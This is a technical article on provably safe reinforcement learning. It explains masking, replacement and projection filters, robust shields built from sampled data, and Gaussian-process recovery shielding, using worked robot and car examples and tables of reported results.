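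The guarantee can be weaker if the property covers only a limited number of steps, such as the 15 steps in an introductory example. The shield can then allow actions that make a violation unavoidable after those steps. The guarantee can also fail when no action meets the threshold, because the tool then allows the least risky actions. An agent that starts outside the safe set can therefore continue training under a threshold of 0, but without a guarantee. Checking that the starting state has an action with zero risk would detect this problem.

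Pranger and Könighofer tested the tools on two grid worlds, using properties without a time limit, and averaged the results over five training runs. In the first, the agent crosses slippery tiles near lava and slips with probability 0.1. In the second, it must avoid an opponent that patrols a fixed route.

| Grid world | Threshold | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lava | 0.01 and 0.001 | High reward early in training, with a small number of violations |
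| Lava | No shield | Reasonable reward, but violations throughout training |
| Opponent | 0 | Quickly learns to reach the goal and keeps avoiding the opponent |
| Opponent | No shield | Low reward, with a steadily rising number of catches |

Only the shield in the second world is designed to enforce its constraint with probability one. It allows for the worst moves the opponent could make, although the opponent follows a fixed route. The agent still learned quickly. The lava test has no run with a threshold of 0, so it doesn't show how much reward the agent would lose if the shield ruled out every avoidable risk.

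The exporter generates the model from the grid world, so the two match. For other environments, users have to write the model and a function that maps each observation to a model state, and an error in either can make the shield unsafe. The tool also stores every state individually, which restricts it to small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic methods, which represent many states at once, and automatic model export for robotics and multi-agent libraries.

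## Connecting the filter to the learning algorithm

A mask or shield specifies which actions the agent may take in each augmented state. The designer must also enforce this restriction while the learning algorithm runs. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways to do so.

| Method | Order of events in one step |
| --- | --- |
| Masking | The filter lists the allowed actions, the policy chooses one of them, and the environment executes it |
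| Replacement | The policy proposes any action, the filter swaps a disallowed one for an allowed one, and the environment executes the result |
| Projection | The policy proposes any action, the filter moves a disallowed one to the nearest allowed one, and the environment executes the result |

If the set of allowed actions is correct and never empty, all of these methods stay within the limit, because only allowed actions reach the environment. They differ in the experience the learner gets.

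Koenighofer and colleagues point out that masking is simple to add to algorithms that already have a masked version, such as PPO and DQN (Q-learning with a neural network). Masking requires the filter to check every action, so the computation grows with the number of actions. Replacement works with any learning algorithm and needs only one known safe action as a fallback.

That fallback can be a fixed action such as braking, or a random allowed one. TempestPy, the library by Pranger and Könighofer, also lets users set the fallback to the least risky action or the allowed action with the highest estimated value. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. The shield picks a substitute only if every action on the list is unsafe.

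Projection needs a measure of distance between actions. Pushing and retreating have no natural distance between them, so projection suits continuous actions such as forces and speeds.

### A masked softmax by hand

Suppose the delivery robot has a third action in the corridor, a detour that leads to Goal with a reward of 3 and no damage. The robot has already been damaged once, so it is in (Corridor, 0), where the filter blocks pushing.

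A policy network gives each action $i$ a score $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The masked version sums over the allowed actions only:

$$\pi_m(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j\ \text{allowed}} e^{z_j}} \quad \text{for allowed } i, \qquad \pi_m(i) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

| Action | Score $z$ | $e^z$ | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
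| push | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0 |
| detour | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 0.731 |
| retreat | 0 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.269 |

The detour's new probability is $2.718/(2.718+1)$. Masking preserves the ratio between the detour and retreating, which is 2.718 in both columns. Software often gets the same result by replacing the blocked action's score with a very large negative number.

A policy-gradient algorithm raises the probability of actions that turn out better than expected. It does this by following the gradient of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. For a chosen action $a$ and an allowed action $i$,

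$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_m(a)}{\partial z_i} = \mathbf{1}[i=a] - \pi_m(i),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=a]$ is 1 if $i$ is the chosen action and 0 if it isn't. For a blocked action the gradient is zero. If the robot takes the detour, the gradient is 0.269 for the detour, −0.269 for retreating and 0 for pushing. A good result therefore shifts probability from retreating to the detour and leaves the score for pushing alone. (That score can still drift, because the network uses the same weights in other states.)

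These gradients are correct for the policy the robot follows only if the algorithm uses the masked probabilities both to choose actions and to compute the update. If it chooses with the mask but updates without it, the gradients become 0.755 for the detour, −0.090 for retreating and −0.665 for pushing, which are gradients for a policy the robot isn't following.

### What the learner should store

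With masking, the proposed and the executed action are the same, so the learner stores one ordinary transition. It should also store the masks. A policy-gradient method needs the current state's mask to recompute the probabilities, and Q-learning needs the next state's mask for its target value:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'\ \text{allowed in}\ s'} Q(s',a').$$

$\gamma$ is the discount factor for rewards and $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of action $a'$ in the next state. Without the mask, the maximum could include an action that the agent can never take. Suppose $\gamma = 1$, and the network has learned from undamaged runs that pushing is worth 10 and applies this estimate to (Corridor, 0). The robot never pushes there, so no experience corrects the estimate, and the short route appears to be worth 10. With the mask, the short route's value is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 3 = 9.3$.

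With replacement or projection, the designer has to choose what to store. Suppose the robot proposes pushing in (Corridor, 0), and the filter makes it retreat. With a penalty of 1 for each intervention, the options are:

| Stored experience | Action | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The proposal | push | 0 |
| The proposal with a penalty | push | −1 |
| The executed action | retreat | 0 |
| Both | push, and separately retreat | −1, and separately 0 |

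Koenighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the executed action, since otherwise the learner credits the action it proposed with the reward earned by the filter's replacement. This is sound for off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that their current policy didn't choose. On-policy algorithms such as PPO assume that the stored actions came from the current policy or a very recent one, and the filter breaks this assumption when it replaces an action.

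Suppose, with the scores above, that the filter replaces pushing with a random allowed action, so the robot takes the detour with probability $0.245 + 0.333 = 0.578$ and retreats otherwise. If every action earns a reward of 1, the average update should be zero because no action is better than another. But if the learner stores the executed action and multiplies the unmasked gradient by the reward, the average update is −0.665 for pushing and about +0.333 for each of the others. If every action earned −1 instead, the signs would reverse and the learner would make pushing more likely. Subtracting an accurate estimate of the average reward would cancel this drift, but the estimate is usually poor early in training.

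For on-policy algorithms, storing the proposal avoids the problem. The learner is then solving a slightly different decision process, in which a disallowed action has the consequences of its replacement. If $\rho(\tilde a \mid s)$ is the probability that the filter substitutes $\tilde a$, the transition probabilities become

$$P_{\text{filter}}(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } a \text{ is allowed in } s,\\ \sum_{\tilde a} \rho(\tilde a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,\tilde a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

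The rewards change in the same way. In (Corridor, 0), "push" has simply become another name for retreating.

### When learning still converges

Alshiekh and colleagues use this idea to show that a shield preserves convergence guarantees. The environment and the shield together form an ordinary Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on every such process also converges on this one. The argument requires that the filter's rule for choosing a substitute action stay fixed over time, although the rule may be random and may depend on the state and the proposed action. It also requires that the learner observe the shield's memory, such as the remaining budget or the number of seconds since the valve last moved.

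Revising the shield during training breaks the first condition, but the argument applies again after the last revision. The argument only preserves a guarantee that the algorithm already has, and algorithms that use deep networks often have no such guarantee.

The second condition matters because the filter's response depends on its memory. Suppose the robot observes "Corridor" but not its remaining budget, and the filter replaces a forbidden push with a retreat. Proposing a push then earns 10 in some runs and 0 in others, depending on the unobserved budget. The average reward for proposing a push depends on how often earlier actions caused damage, so it can change whenever the robot changes its route. The convergence proof requires the next state and reward to depend only on the observed state and action, but here they also depend on the budget.

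Hiding the budget can also reduce reward. A robot that always proposes pushing earns 9 on average, while one that observes its budget can take the detour after being damaged and earn 9.3. A ranked list would fix this example, because the filter would skip pushing and execute the detour. A ranked list would not help if the best ranking of the allowed actions also depended on the budget.

### Continuous actions

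Consider a car at position 6 with a speed of 3 and a wall just beyond position 10. At each step it chooses an acceleration $a$ between −1 and 1, which changes its speed, and then moves by the new speed. To be sure of stopping by position 10, it has to choose an acceleration of −2/3 or less now and brake fully afterwards. The allowed set is therefore the interval from −1 to −2/3.

If the policy proposes an acceleration of 1, projection changes it to −2/3. In general, the filter solves

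$$\min_{\tilde a}\ \lVert \tilde a - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } \tilde a \text{ being allowed.}$$

If linear inequalities describe the allowed set, this is a quadratic program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

Projection maps many different proposals to the edge of the allowed set. If the policy draws accelerations from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, about 91% of its proposals become exactly −2/3. In the next step, the only acceleration that still stops the car in time is −1. Krasowski and colleagues saw the allowed set shrink in this way in their experiments. They also found that small numerical errors could leave the optimization without a solution, so a projection filter needs a fallback controller.

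The edge also causes a problem for learning. Proposals of 0 and 1 have the same result, so a small change to either has no effect and doesn't show the learner how to improve. Krasowski and colleagues report that Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) found that Q-learning needs no change if it stores the proposal, but that policy-gradient methods must include the projection in their gradient.

A well-known version of projection is the safety layer from *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), by Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues. It uses a learned linear model of how an action changes a safety signal $c$, such as closeness to a wall:

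$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a.$$

A neural network supplies the vector $g(s)$. If the signal must stay below $C$, the nearest action that meets the limit has a simple formula:

$$\tilde a = a - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{c(s) + g(s)^{\top}a - C}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\right).$$

With $c = 8$, $C = 10$, $g = (2,1)$ and a proposal of $(1,1)$, the predicted signal is 11, which is 1 above the limit. Then $\lambda = 1/5$, and the corrected action is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which brings the prediction to 10. With several signals, the layer corrects only for the one with the largest $\lambda$. This correction is exact if at most one limit requires a correction.

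The layer is fast, but like the one-step mask it checks only the next step. Even with perfect predictions, it would let the car accelerate by 1, because the car would then be at position 10, still within the limit. But its speed would be 4, and even full braking would take it to position 13 in the following step, past the limit. Projection onto the interval from −1 to −2/3 avoids this, so the weakness is in the allowed set rather than in projection. The learned model adds a second source of error, and Krasowski and colleagues classify the layer as a method that can miss unsafe actions.

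Masking can also handle continuous actions. Krasowski and colleagues propose rescaling the whole action range to fit the allowed range. For one dimension, with a full range from $l$ to $u$ and an allowed range from $l'$ to $u'$,

$$\tilde a = l' + (a-l)\,\frac{u'-l'}{u-l}.$$

If the full range is −1 to 1 and the allowed range is −0.4 to 0.4, rescaling turns a proposal of 0.5 into 0.2. Proposals outside the allowed range no longer all map to its edge. The learner should store the original 0.5, because rescaling changes nearly every action whenever the allowed range is smaller than the full one.

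The method requires the allowed set to be a box with the same centre as the full action space. If the set of safe actions has another shape, the filter has to use a smaller box inside it, which excludes some safe actions. In the car example, no such box exists because the centre, an acceleration of 0, is unsafe.

### A comparison on a simulated quadrotor

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a small simulated quadrotor in position. The quadrotor flies in a vertical plane with two controls and random but bounded disturbances. Every filter used the same precomputed safe set. The researchers trained five learners (continuous and discrete PPO, DQN, and the continuous-action algorithms TD3 and SAC) with ten random seeds each.

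No filtered agent left the safe set. The methods differed more clearly on the quadrotor than on the pendulum. The quadrotor results below cover three of the learners and come from 30 test episodes after training, with the filter on. During training, these learners stored the proposed action. Returns closer to zero are better, and percentages show the share of steps in which the filter changed the action.

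| Method | Continuous PPO | Discrete PPO | TD3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Replacement, random | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) |
| Replacement, fail-safe controller | −0.27 (27%) | −0.34 (41%) | −0.26 (5%) |
| Projection | −0.31 (47%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Averaged over all five learners, random replacement earned more reward than projection or masking. But the ranking depends on the learner, since masking was the best method for TD3 and the worst filter for continuous PPO. The standard deviations for PPO are mostly around 0.1, so several of the differences could be due to chance.

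The table has no percentages for masking because Krasowski and colleagues measured its intervention rate from the size of the allowed set instead. Their finding that replacement relies less on the filter than masking does therefore compares two different quantities. Replacement can be fairly compared with projection. With SAC, the filter corrected 5% of steps under random replacement and 52% under projection.

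The choice of stored action mattered as much as the choice of filter. Under random replacement, storing the executed action instead of the proposed one lowered discrete PPO's return from −0.13 to −0.42 and raised its intervention rate from 2% to 82%. TD3, which is off-policy, did about equally well either way, with returns of −0.18 for the executed action and −0.19 for the proposed one. These results fit the argument about on-policy learning and mean that Koenighofer and colleagues' advice to credit the executed action needs an exception for algorithms like PPO.

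Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement for continuous actions, and recommend projection mainly when the designer already has a suitable controller. They consider masking easy and effective for discrete actions. Their comparison uses two low-dimensional tasks, which is a narrow basis for a general ranking, and they ask for tests on more complex ones. In narrower comparisons they cite, Ceusters and colleagues (2023) found that a fail-safe substitute outperformed a random one in energy management, and Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) found that masking learned slightly faster than projection in adaptive cruise control.

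The more recent experiments by Koenighofer and colleagues and by Pranger and Könighofer test a masked PPO agent against an unshielded one, so they don't show how the different ways of connecting a shield compare.

### Learners that rely on the filter

A filter can keep an agent safe even if the agent doesn't learn to act safely. Suppose the robot stores the actions it proposes for training, and the filter replaces a forbidden push with the detour. In (Corridor, 0), proposing a push and proposing the detour then both earn 3, so the robot has no reason to prefer the detour. If it learns to propose the push, the filter intervenes in the 10% of runs that reach this state. If the filter were then removed, the robot would exceed its budget in 2% of runs, the same rate as if it had trained without a filter.

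Masking has the same effect through a different mechanism. The robot never experiences the consequences of pushing in (Corridor, 0), so training there never lowers the score for pushing. If the designer removed the mask from the earlier example, the robot would push with probability 0.665.

Punishing the agent for unsafe proposals discourages them but doesn't guarantee that none remain in the final policy. Even if they used punishments during training, Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield on afterward.

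In theory, penalizing interventions doesn't lower the best achievable reward if the agent observes the shield's memory, because any agent that triggers the filter could propose the substitute action itself, with the same result and no penalty. With a penalty of 1, the robot receives 2 for proposing a push in (Corridor, 0) and 3 for proposing the detour, so it learns to propose the detour. But if the robot can't observe its budget, a penalty above 63 makes it stop pushing altogether, even in the 90% of runs where pushing is safe.

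Krasowski and colleagues found that penalties improved the average return and reduced interventions for both replacement and projection. The individual quadrotor results are less uniform.

| Learner and filter | Intervention rate, without and with penalty | Return, without and with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrete PPO, projection | 46%, 2% | −0.34, −0.24 |
| Discrete PPO, fail-safe replacement | 41%, 1% | −0.34, −0.19 |
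| Continuous PPO, random replacement | 23%, 10% | −0.39, −0.28 |
| Continuous PPO, fail-safe replacement | 27%, 8% | −0.27, −0.31 |
| TD3, random replacement | 12%, 13% | −0.19, −0.21 |

The penalty greatly reduced interventions for PPO in these cases but not for TD3, and fewer interventions didn't always mean a higher return. In the grid world with a moving opponent, Alshiekh and colleagues found that agents trained with penalties learned a suboptimal path. The only agent that found the best path ranked three actions and received no penalties. A penalty is worth trying, but its size needs testing on the task.

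Agents can also learn to rely less on the filter without a penalty designed for that purpose. Dalal and colleagues recorded training episodes of a simulated spaceship in a corridor, colouring the ship red in proportion to the safety layer's correction. The ship turned red less often as the agent learned to avoid the walls itself. A falling intervention rate is a useful sign during training, but to find out how the agent behaves without the filter, a designer has to switch the filter off in a simulator and count the violations.

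## Obtaining the model or safe set that the guarantee rests on

Masking, replacement and projection keep an agent within its limit only if the filter works from a correct set of allowed actions. To compute that set, the designer must know something about the environment before the agent starts, and some mechanisms require more knowledge than others.

| Mechanism | What the designer must know beforehand | What the designer can then guarantee |
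| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget state with a finite penalty | How to measure the cost of each step | No fixed limit on violations, during or after training |
| Exact budget mask | Every possible outcome of every action, and the damage it can cause | No run exceeds the budget |
| Shield for a temporal rule | An abstraction that includes every outcome relevant to the rule | No run breaks the rule |
| Robust shield | Samples of every action in every state, plus either the possible transitions or the smallest positive probability | With a stated confidence, the chance of a violation stays below a threshold |
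| Recovery controller | A controller, a region where it keeps the system safe, and a model of the dynamics | Certainty if the model is exact, a probability if it comes from data |

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) similarly compares six families of methods and, for each one, lists something the designer must supply in advance.

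### Why an agent can't learn safely from nothing

Suppose a robot has used up its budget and must choose between two actions, A and B, neither of which it has tried. In one possible environment, A always causes damage and B never does. In another, it is the other way round. The robot cannot tell from what it has observed so far which environment it is in.

If the robot picks A with probability $p$, it exceeds its budget with probability $p$ in the first environment and $1-p$ in the second. These probabilities add up to one, so in at least one environment the robot has a 50% or higher chance of exceeding its budget on its first try. A better learning algorithm can change $p$, but it can't make both probabilities zero.

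With a little prior knowledge, the designer can build a safe mask before learning which actions are harmless. Suppose the delivery robot knows its map and that one step causes at most one unit of damage. The designer can then compute the minimal required budgets as if every action could cause damage. The long route, pushing and retreating each need a budget of 1. The short route needs 2, because it leads into the corridor, where the robot must take another action that could cause damage. With a budget of 1, the mask allows only the long route. The robot never exceeds its budget, but it earns only 2 per run and never reaches the corridor, so it never learns that retreating is harmless.

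If the designer also knows that retreating is harmless, the requirement for the short route falls to 1. The robot can then take the short route from its first run and push only if it is undamaged. This earns an average of 9 units of reward per run, 7 more than without that knowledge. The robot can also record how often pushing causes damage without ever exceeding the budget.

### Finding every possible outcome by sampling

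A designer who doesn't know which outcomes are possible can try to learn them from data. The estimated probabilities don't have to be accurate, because the minimal required budget depends only on the support. If pushing causes damage in 20% of attempts and the designer estimates 3%, the mask is still correct, and it would be wrong only if the estimate were zero.

Castellano and colleagues work out how many samples this takes. They assume a sampler, such as a simulator, that can try any action in any state on demand. The designer tries each state-action pair $N$ times and treats every outcome that occurs at least once as possible. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least $\mu$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the designer finds all of them, provided that

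$$N \ge \frac{1}{\mu}\log\frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and the logarithm is natural.

An outcome with probability at least $\mu$ fails to appear in $N$ independent samples with probability at most $(1-\mu)^N$, which is no more than $e^{-\mu N}$. An outcome consists of a next state and whether damage occurs, so there are at most $2|S|^2|A|$ combinations of state, action and outcome. The chance of missing any outcome with probability at least $\mu$ is therefore at most $2|S|^2|A|\,e^{-\mu N}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $N$ gives the bound.

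The delivery robot has three states and two actions, and its rarest outcome is damage on the short route, so $\mu = 0.1$. For $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is $10 \times \log 720 = 65.8$, which rounds up to 66 samples per state-action pair.

| Samples per pair | Chance of missing damage from pushing | Chance of missing damage on the short route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10.7% | 34.9% |
| 30 | 0.12% | 4.2% |
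| 66 | Less than one in a million | 0.1% |

With 66 samples, the designer's actual chance of missing something is about 0.1%, far below the permitted 5%. The bound allows for 36 combinations, most of which can't happen in this small example.

Ten samples are too few, because with probability $0.8^{10} = 0.107$ all ten pushes are harmless and the designer concludes that pushing needs no budget. The mask then lets the robot push from (Corridor, 0). Since pushing gives a reward of 10 and retreating gives none, the robot learns to push every time, and it exceeds its budget in 2% of runs, as often as it would with no mask.

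Missing the possibility of damage on the short route is more likely, but it does no harm when the budget is 1, because the robot still notices damage when it happens, its remaining budget falls to 0, and the mask blocks pushing. With a budget of 0, the same omission would let the robot take the short route and exceed its budget in 10% of runs.

Both mistakes make the mask too permissive, as does every sampling error of this kind. Sampling only produces outcomes that are possible, so the only error is to miss some of them, which never makes the estimated budgets too high. A designer who is unsure whether an outcome can occur should therefore include it.

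### The smallest probability has to come from somewhere else

The bound requires the designer to know $\mu$, or at least a positive number no larger than $\mu$. The designer can't get this from the samples, because however many harmless pushes they have seen, damage could still occur with a probability too small for them to have observed it.

Suppose the designer assumes $\mu = 0.1$ but pushing causes damage once in a thousand attempts. Sixty-six samples then have a 94% chance of containing no damage. With the correct $\mu$, the bound requires about 6,600 samples per pair, or about 6.6 million if damage occurs once in a million attempts.

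The designer can sometimes know $\mu$, for instance when a simulator draws its random events from a documented table. The designer of a physical robot is much less likely to know a lower limit on the probability of every possible accident. It is often easier to list the possible accidents from an understanding of the machine, and a designer with a complete list doesn't need the samples.

Castellano and colleagues point out that detecting transitions takes fewer samples than estimating their probabilities. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their method needs $1/\mu$ samples per state-action pair, where $\mu$ is the smallest transition probability the designer cares about. Learning a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward needs $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\mu = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first expression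 equals 10 and the second equals 100 million. For the same $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$, the advantage disappears if the designer cares about accidents with a probability below one in 100 million.

Collecting the data can also be dangerous. Trying pushing and the short route 66 times each causes damage about 20 times on average. This is harmless in a simulator, but a simulator produces only the outcomes that its programmers included.

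### Robust shielding

A designer who will accept a small chance of violation needs to estimate the transition probabilities as well as which transitions are possible. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces point estimates, which treat the observed frequencies as exact, with intervals and builds a shield for the worst case within them.

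1. In a simulator, the designer samples every action in every state and counts how often each next state occurs.
2. For each transition, the designer computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown probability that contains the true value with at least a chosen confidence.
3. The designer treats the result as a game. The agent chooses actions, and an adversary chooses the transition probabilities from the intervals so as to make a violation as likely as possible.
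4. The resulting shield allows only those choices that keep the worst-case probability of a violation within a limit $p$. (To do this, it tracks how much of that probability remains.)

The third step computes an upper bound $\beta(s)$ on the probability of a violation from state $s$ if the agent acts as safely as it can:

$$\beta(s) = \min_a \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\beta(s').$$

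Here $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of distributions that fit the intervals, $\beta$ is 1 in every state that breaks the rule, and $s$ includes the automaton's state if the rule needs an automaton. If $\beta$ exceeds $p$ in the initial state, the designer can't build the shield without more data.

For the delivery robot, suppose the observed frequencies match the true ones. The table uses 95% intervals and shows the worst case for a robot that takes the short route and always pushes.

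| Samples of each action | Chance of damage on the short route | Chance of damage from pushing | Worst-case chance of exceeding the budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.003–0.445 | 0.025–0.556 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.049–0.176 | 0.127–0.292 | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.082–0.120 | 0.176–0.226 | 2.7% |

The point estimate is 2% in every row. If $p$ is 5%, a shield based on point estimates lets the robot push every time even with ten samples, while the robust shield does so only with 1,000. This caution is useful when the sample is unlucky. If none of ten pushes causes damage, the point estimate is zero, but the interval for pushing runs from 0 to 0.31 and the worst case is still 14%.

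Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield allows meets the limit for all probabilities within the intervals. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the shielded agent can earn as much reward as any policy that meets the limit for all these probabilities, or nearly as much if $\beta$ is only approximate. As the number of samples grows, the intervals shrink and the unnecessary caution disappears.

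### What the confidence level covers

A robust shield's guarantee involves both a limit $p$ on the chance that a run violates the constraint and a confidence level for the probability intervals estimated from data. In the experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the confidence level is 95%. If many designers each collected their own data, at least 95% of them would get intervals that all contain the true probabilities, and their shields would keep the chance of a violation below $p$ during and after training. The others would have no guarantee and could not tell this from their data.

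All the intervals must be correct at once, so each one needs a much higher confidence than 95%. A grid with 225 states and 5 actions has up to $225^2 \times 5 = 253{,}125$ transitions, and each interval may then fail with probability about two in ten million. For a transition that never occurs in 1,000 samples, the higher confidence raises the upper end of the interval from 0.4% to 1.6%.

Such an interval can never rule out a transition, because its upper end is always above zero. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that the designer knows either which transitions are possible or the minimum probability $p_{\min}$ of any possible transition, which is the same kind of knowledge as $\mu$. In the second case, the designer adds up the lower ends of the intervals for the outcomes observed so far. If the sum exceeds $1 - p_{\min}$, less than $p_{\min}$ of the probability remains,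 so no other outcome is possible.

With $p_{\min} = 0.1$ and a single 95% interval, 36 identical results are enough to rule out any other outcome of retreating. Pushing takes more data because it has two outcomes, and the lower ends of their intervals must add up to more than 0.9 to rule out a third. They add up to only about 0.83 after 100 attempts with 20 damages, but to about 0.95 after 1,000 attempts with 200 damages.

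The intervals don't help a designer who wants the guarantee to hold with probability one. When $p = 0$, the adversary can give a positive probability to every transition that hasn't been ruled out, and the size of that probability doesn't matter. The robust shield therefore allows the same actions as an ordinary shield computed from the support.

### Robust shields against point estimates

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and a Pac-Man game, taking from 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. One shield used the exact model, one used point estimates, and two were robust, one with knowledge of the possible transitions and one without.

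With few samples, it was sometimes impossible to build a robust shield, as in the version of Pac-Man where the agent slips. Wherever one could be built, the agent met the required safety level. Its return was low at small sample sizes, when the intervals were wide, and rose towards the return with the exact model as the number of samples increased. With a shield built from point estimates, the agent often got a higher return at small sample sizes, but it frequently missed the required safety level at small and moderate ones.

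This is good evidence against treating estimates as exact. It is weaker evidence that the robust shields meet their limits, because each result covers only 45 episodes, 15 for each of three random seeds. The proof is more convincing on that point. An agent that broke its rule in 5% of episodes would still have about a 10% chance of completing all 45 without a violation, and one task has a limit of 1%.

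The limits in these tests also range from 1% to 50%, so none of them approaches an almost-sure constraint. In one grid world, the agent is allowed to hit a bomb in up to half of all runs.

The number of samples grows with the number of states, so it helps to leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. The Pac-Man maze has 28 free cells, so there are up to $2^{28}$ (about 268 million) arrangements of coins. The shield doesn't track the coins, so it needs only 4,624 states. Even so, at 20,000 samples per state-action pair, a grid with 225 states and 5 actions requires 22.5 million simulated steps.

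### Safe sets when the state is continuous

A designer can't sample every position and speed of a car. In control engineering, the usual counterpart of a safe set is a control invariant set, in which each state has an action that keeps the system inside the set. If the whole set lies within the safety limits, an agent that never leaves it stays safe.

Consider again the car that must not pass position 10 and can change its speed by at most 1 per step. If it is at position $x$ with a whole-number speed $v$ and brakes as hard as it can, it covers another $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = v(v-1)/2$. It can therefore still stop in time if

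$$x + \frac{v(v-1)}{2} \le 10.$$

At position 6, a speed of 3 gives 9, which is safe, and a speed of 4 gives 12, which isn't.

Most systems have no such formula, so engineers compute the set numerically. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backwards from the forbidden states, much as one does to calculate a shield's safe set, but it solves a differential equation. It requires a model of the dynamics and a bound on disturbances such as wind. Apart from numerical errors, the guarantee covers every disturbance within the bound, so it is as strong as an exact shield's.

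The drawback is that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for the car's position and speed, but would have $10^{22}$ for a simulated robot with 11 variables.

### Checking for a way back

Model-predictive shielding avoids computing the whole safe set. The designer supplies a backup controller and a small invariant set in which that controller is known to keep the system safe. Whenever the agent proposes an action, the shield simulates that action followed by a fixed number of steps under the backup controller. If the simulation reaches the invariant set without breaking a limit, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the backup controller takes over, since the previous check confirmed that it can bring the system back to the invariant set.

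For the car, the backup controller brakes fully, and the invariant set contains the states in which the car is stopped at or before position 10. When the car is at position 6 with a speed of 3, keeping that speed takes it to 9 in the simulation, and braking then takes it to 11, so the shield blocks the action. Slowing down by 1 takes it to 8, and braking then stops it at 9, so the shield allows the action.

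According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026), the original method by Bastani (2021) assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and known to the designer. The guarantee then holds with certainty. The shield may still refuse some safe actions, because a better controller might find a way back to safety where the backup controller can't.

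Random dynamics make the check harder. A statistical version by Bastani and colleagues simulates many random futures from a known model. For a risk of at most $\varepsilon$ at one step with confidence $1-\delta$, it needs about

$$K = \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log(1/(1-\varepsilon))} + 1$$

simulations. For $\delta = 0.01$, that is about 46,000 when $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ and 460,000 when $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, for every action the agent proposes. (Goodall gives the first figure for the second risk.) No finite number of simulations brings $\varepsilon$ down to zero.

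### Learning the dynamics with a Gaussian process

Goodall keeps the backup controller but learns the dynamics from data with a Gaussian process. This statistical model gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty, which is larger where there are fewer data. The shield uses it to predict the system's state after the proposed action and after each step of the backup controller. It surrounds each prediction with an ellipsoid meant to contain the true state with high probability. The agent may take the proposed action if all the ellipsoids lie within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the invariant set.

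The method rests on several assumptions:

- The designer already has a linear backup controller and an invariant set for it, and every run starts inside that set.
- The disturbances have a known bound, and the designer knows the size of the sensor noise.
- The Gaussian process is well calibrated, meaning that its errors stay within its stated uncertainty, with probability at least $1-\delta$.
- The predicted distributions are close enough to Gaussian for the ellipsoids to be accurate.

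Under these assumptions, "guaranteed" means that with confidence $1-\delta$ the probability of a violation in one run is at most $\varepsilon$. The risks of individual steps add up, so in a test with 1,000 steps and a permitted risk of $10^{-4}$ per step, the total permitted risk is 0.1. The guarantee is then that a run avoids violations with probability at least 90%.

The last assumption is doubtful. In one obstacle-avoidance task, Goodall's statistical tests rejected a Gaussian shape at 13 of 21 prediction steps, including all of the last nine. With 5,000 samples, such tests detect even small deviations, and Goodall considers them mostly negligible. But a risk of one in 10,000 depends on the extreme tails of the distribution, where a small deviation can change the risk substantially.

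The formula for the ellipsoids also takes their size from a one-dimensional normal distribution. With a stated risk of $10^{-5}$, an ellipsoid of that size in four dimensions contains about 99.89% of a Gaussian distribution, not the required 99.999%. The ellipsoids would have to be larger to justify the stated probability.

In the experiments, the shielded agent had no violations at the end of training on any of the ten tasks. The table gives the average return over five runs for four of these tasks, with the share of safe runs in brackets.

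| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Model-predictive shielding | CPO | Lagrangian PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balance a pole at a target speed | 30.7 (100%) | 43.2 (100%) | 152.0 (98%) | 171.0 (81%) |
| Drive up a mountain | 91.3 (100%) | 85.1 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88%) |
| Avoid a badly placed obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | −1.8 (100%) | 15.3 (94%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

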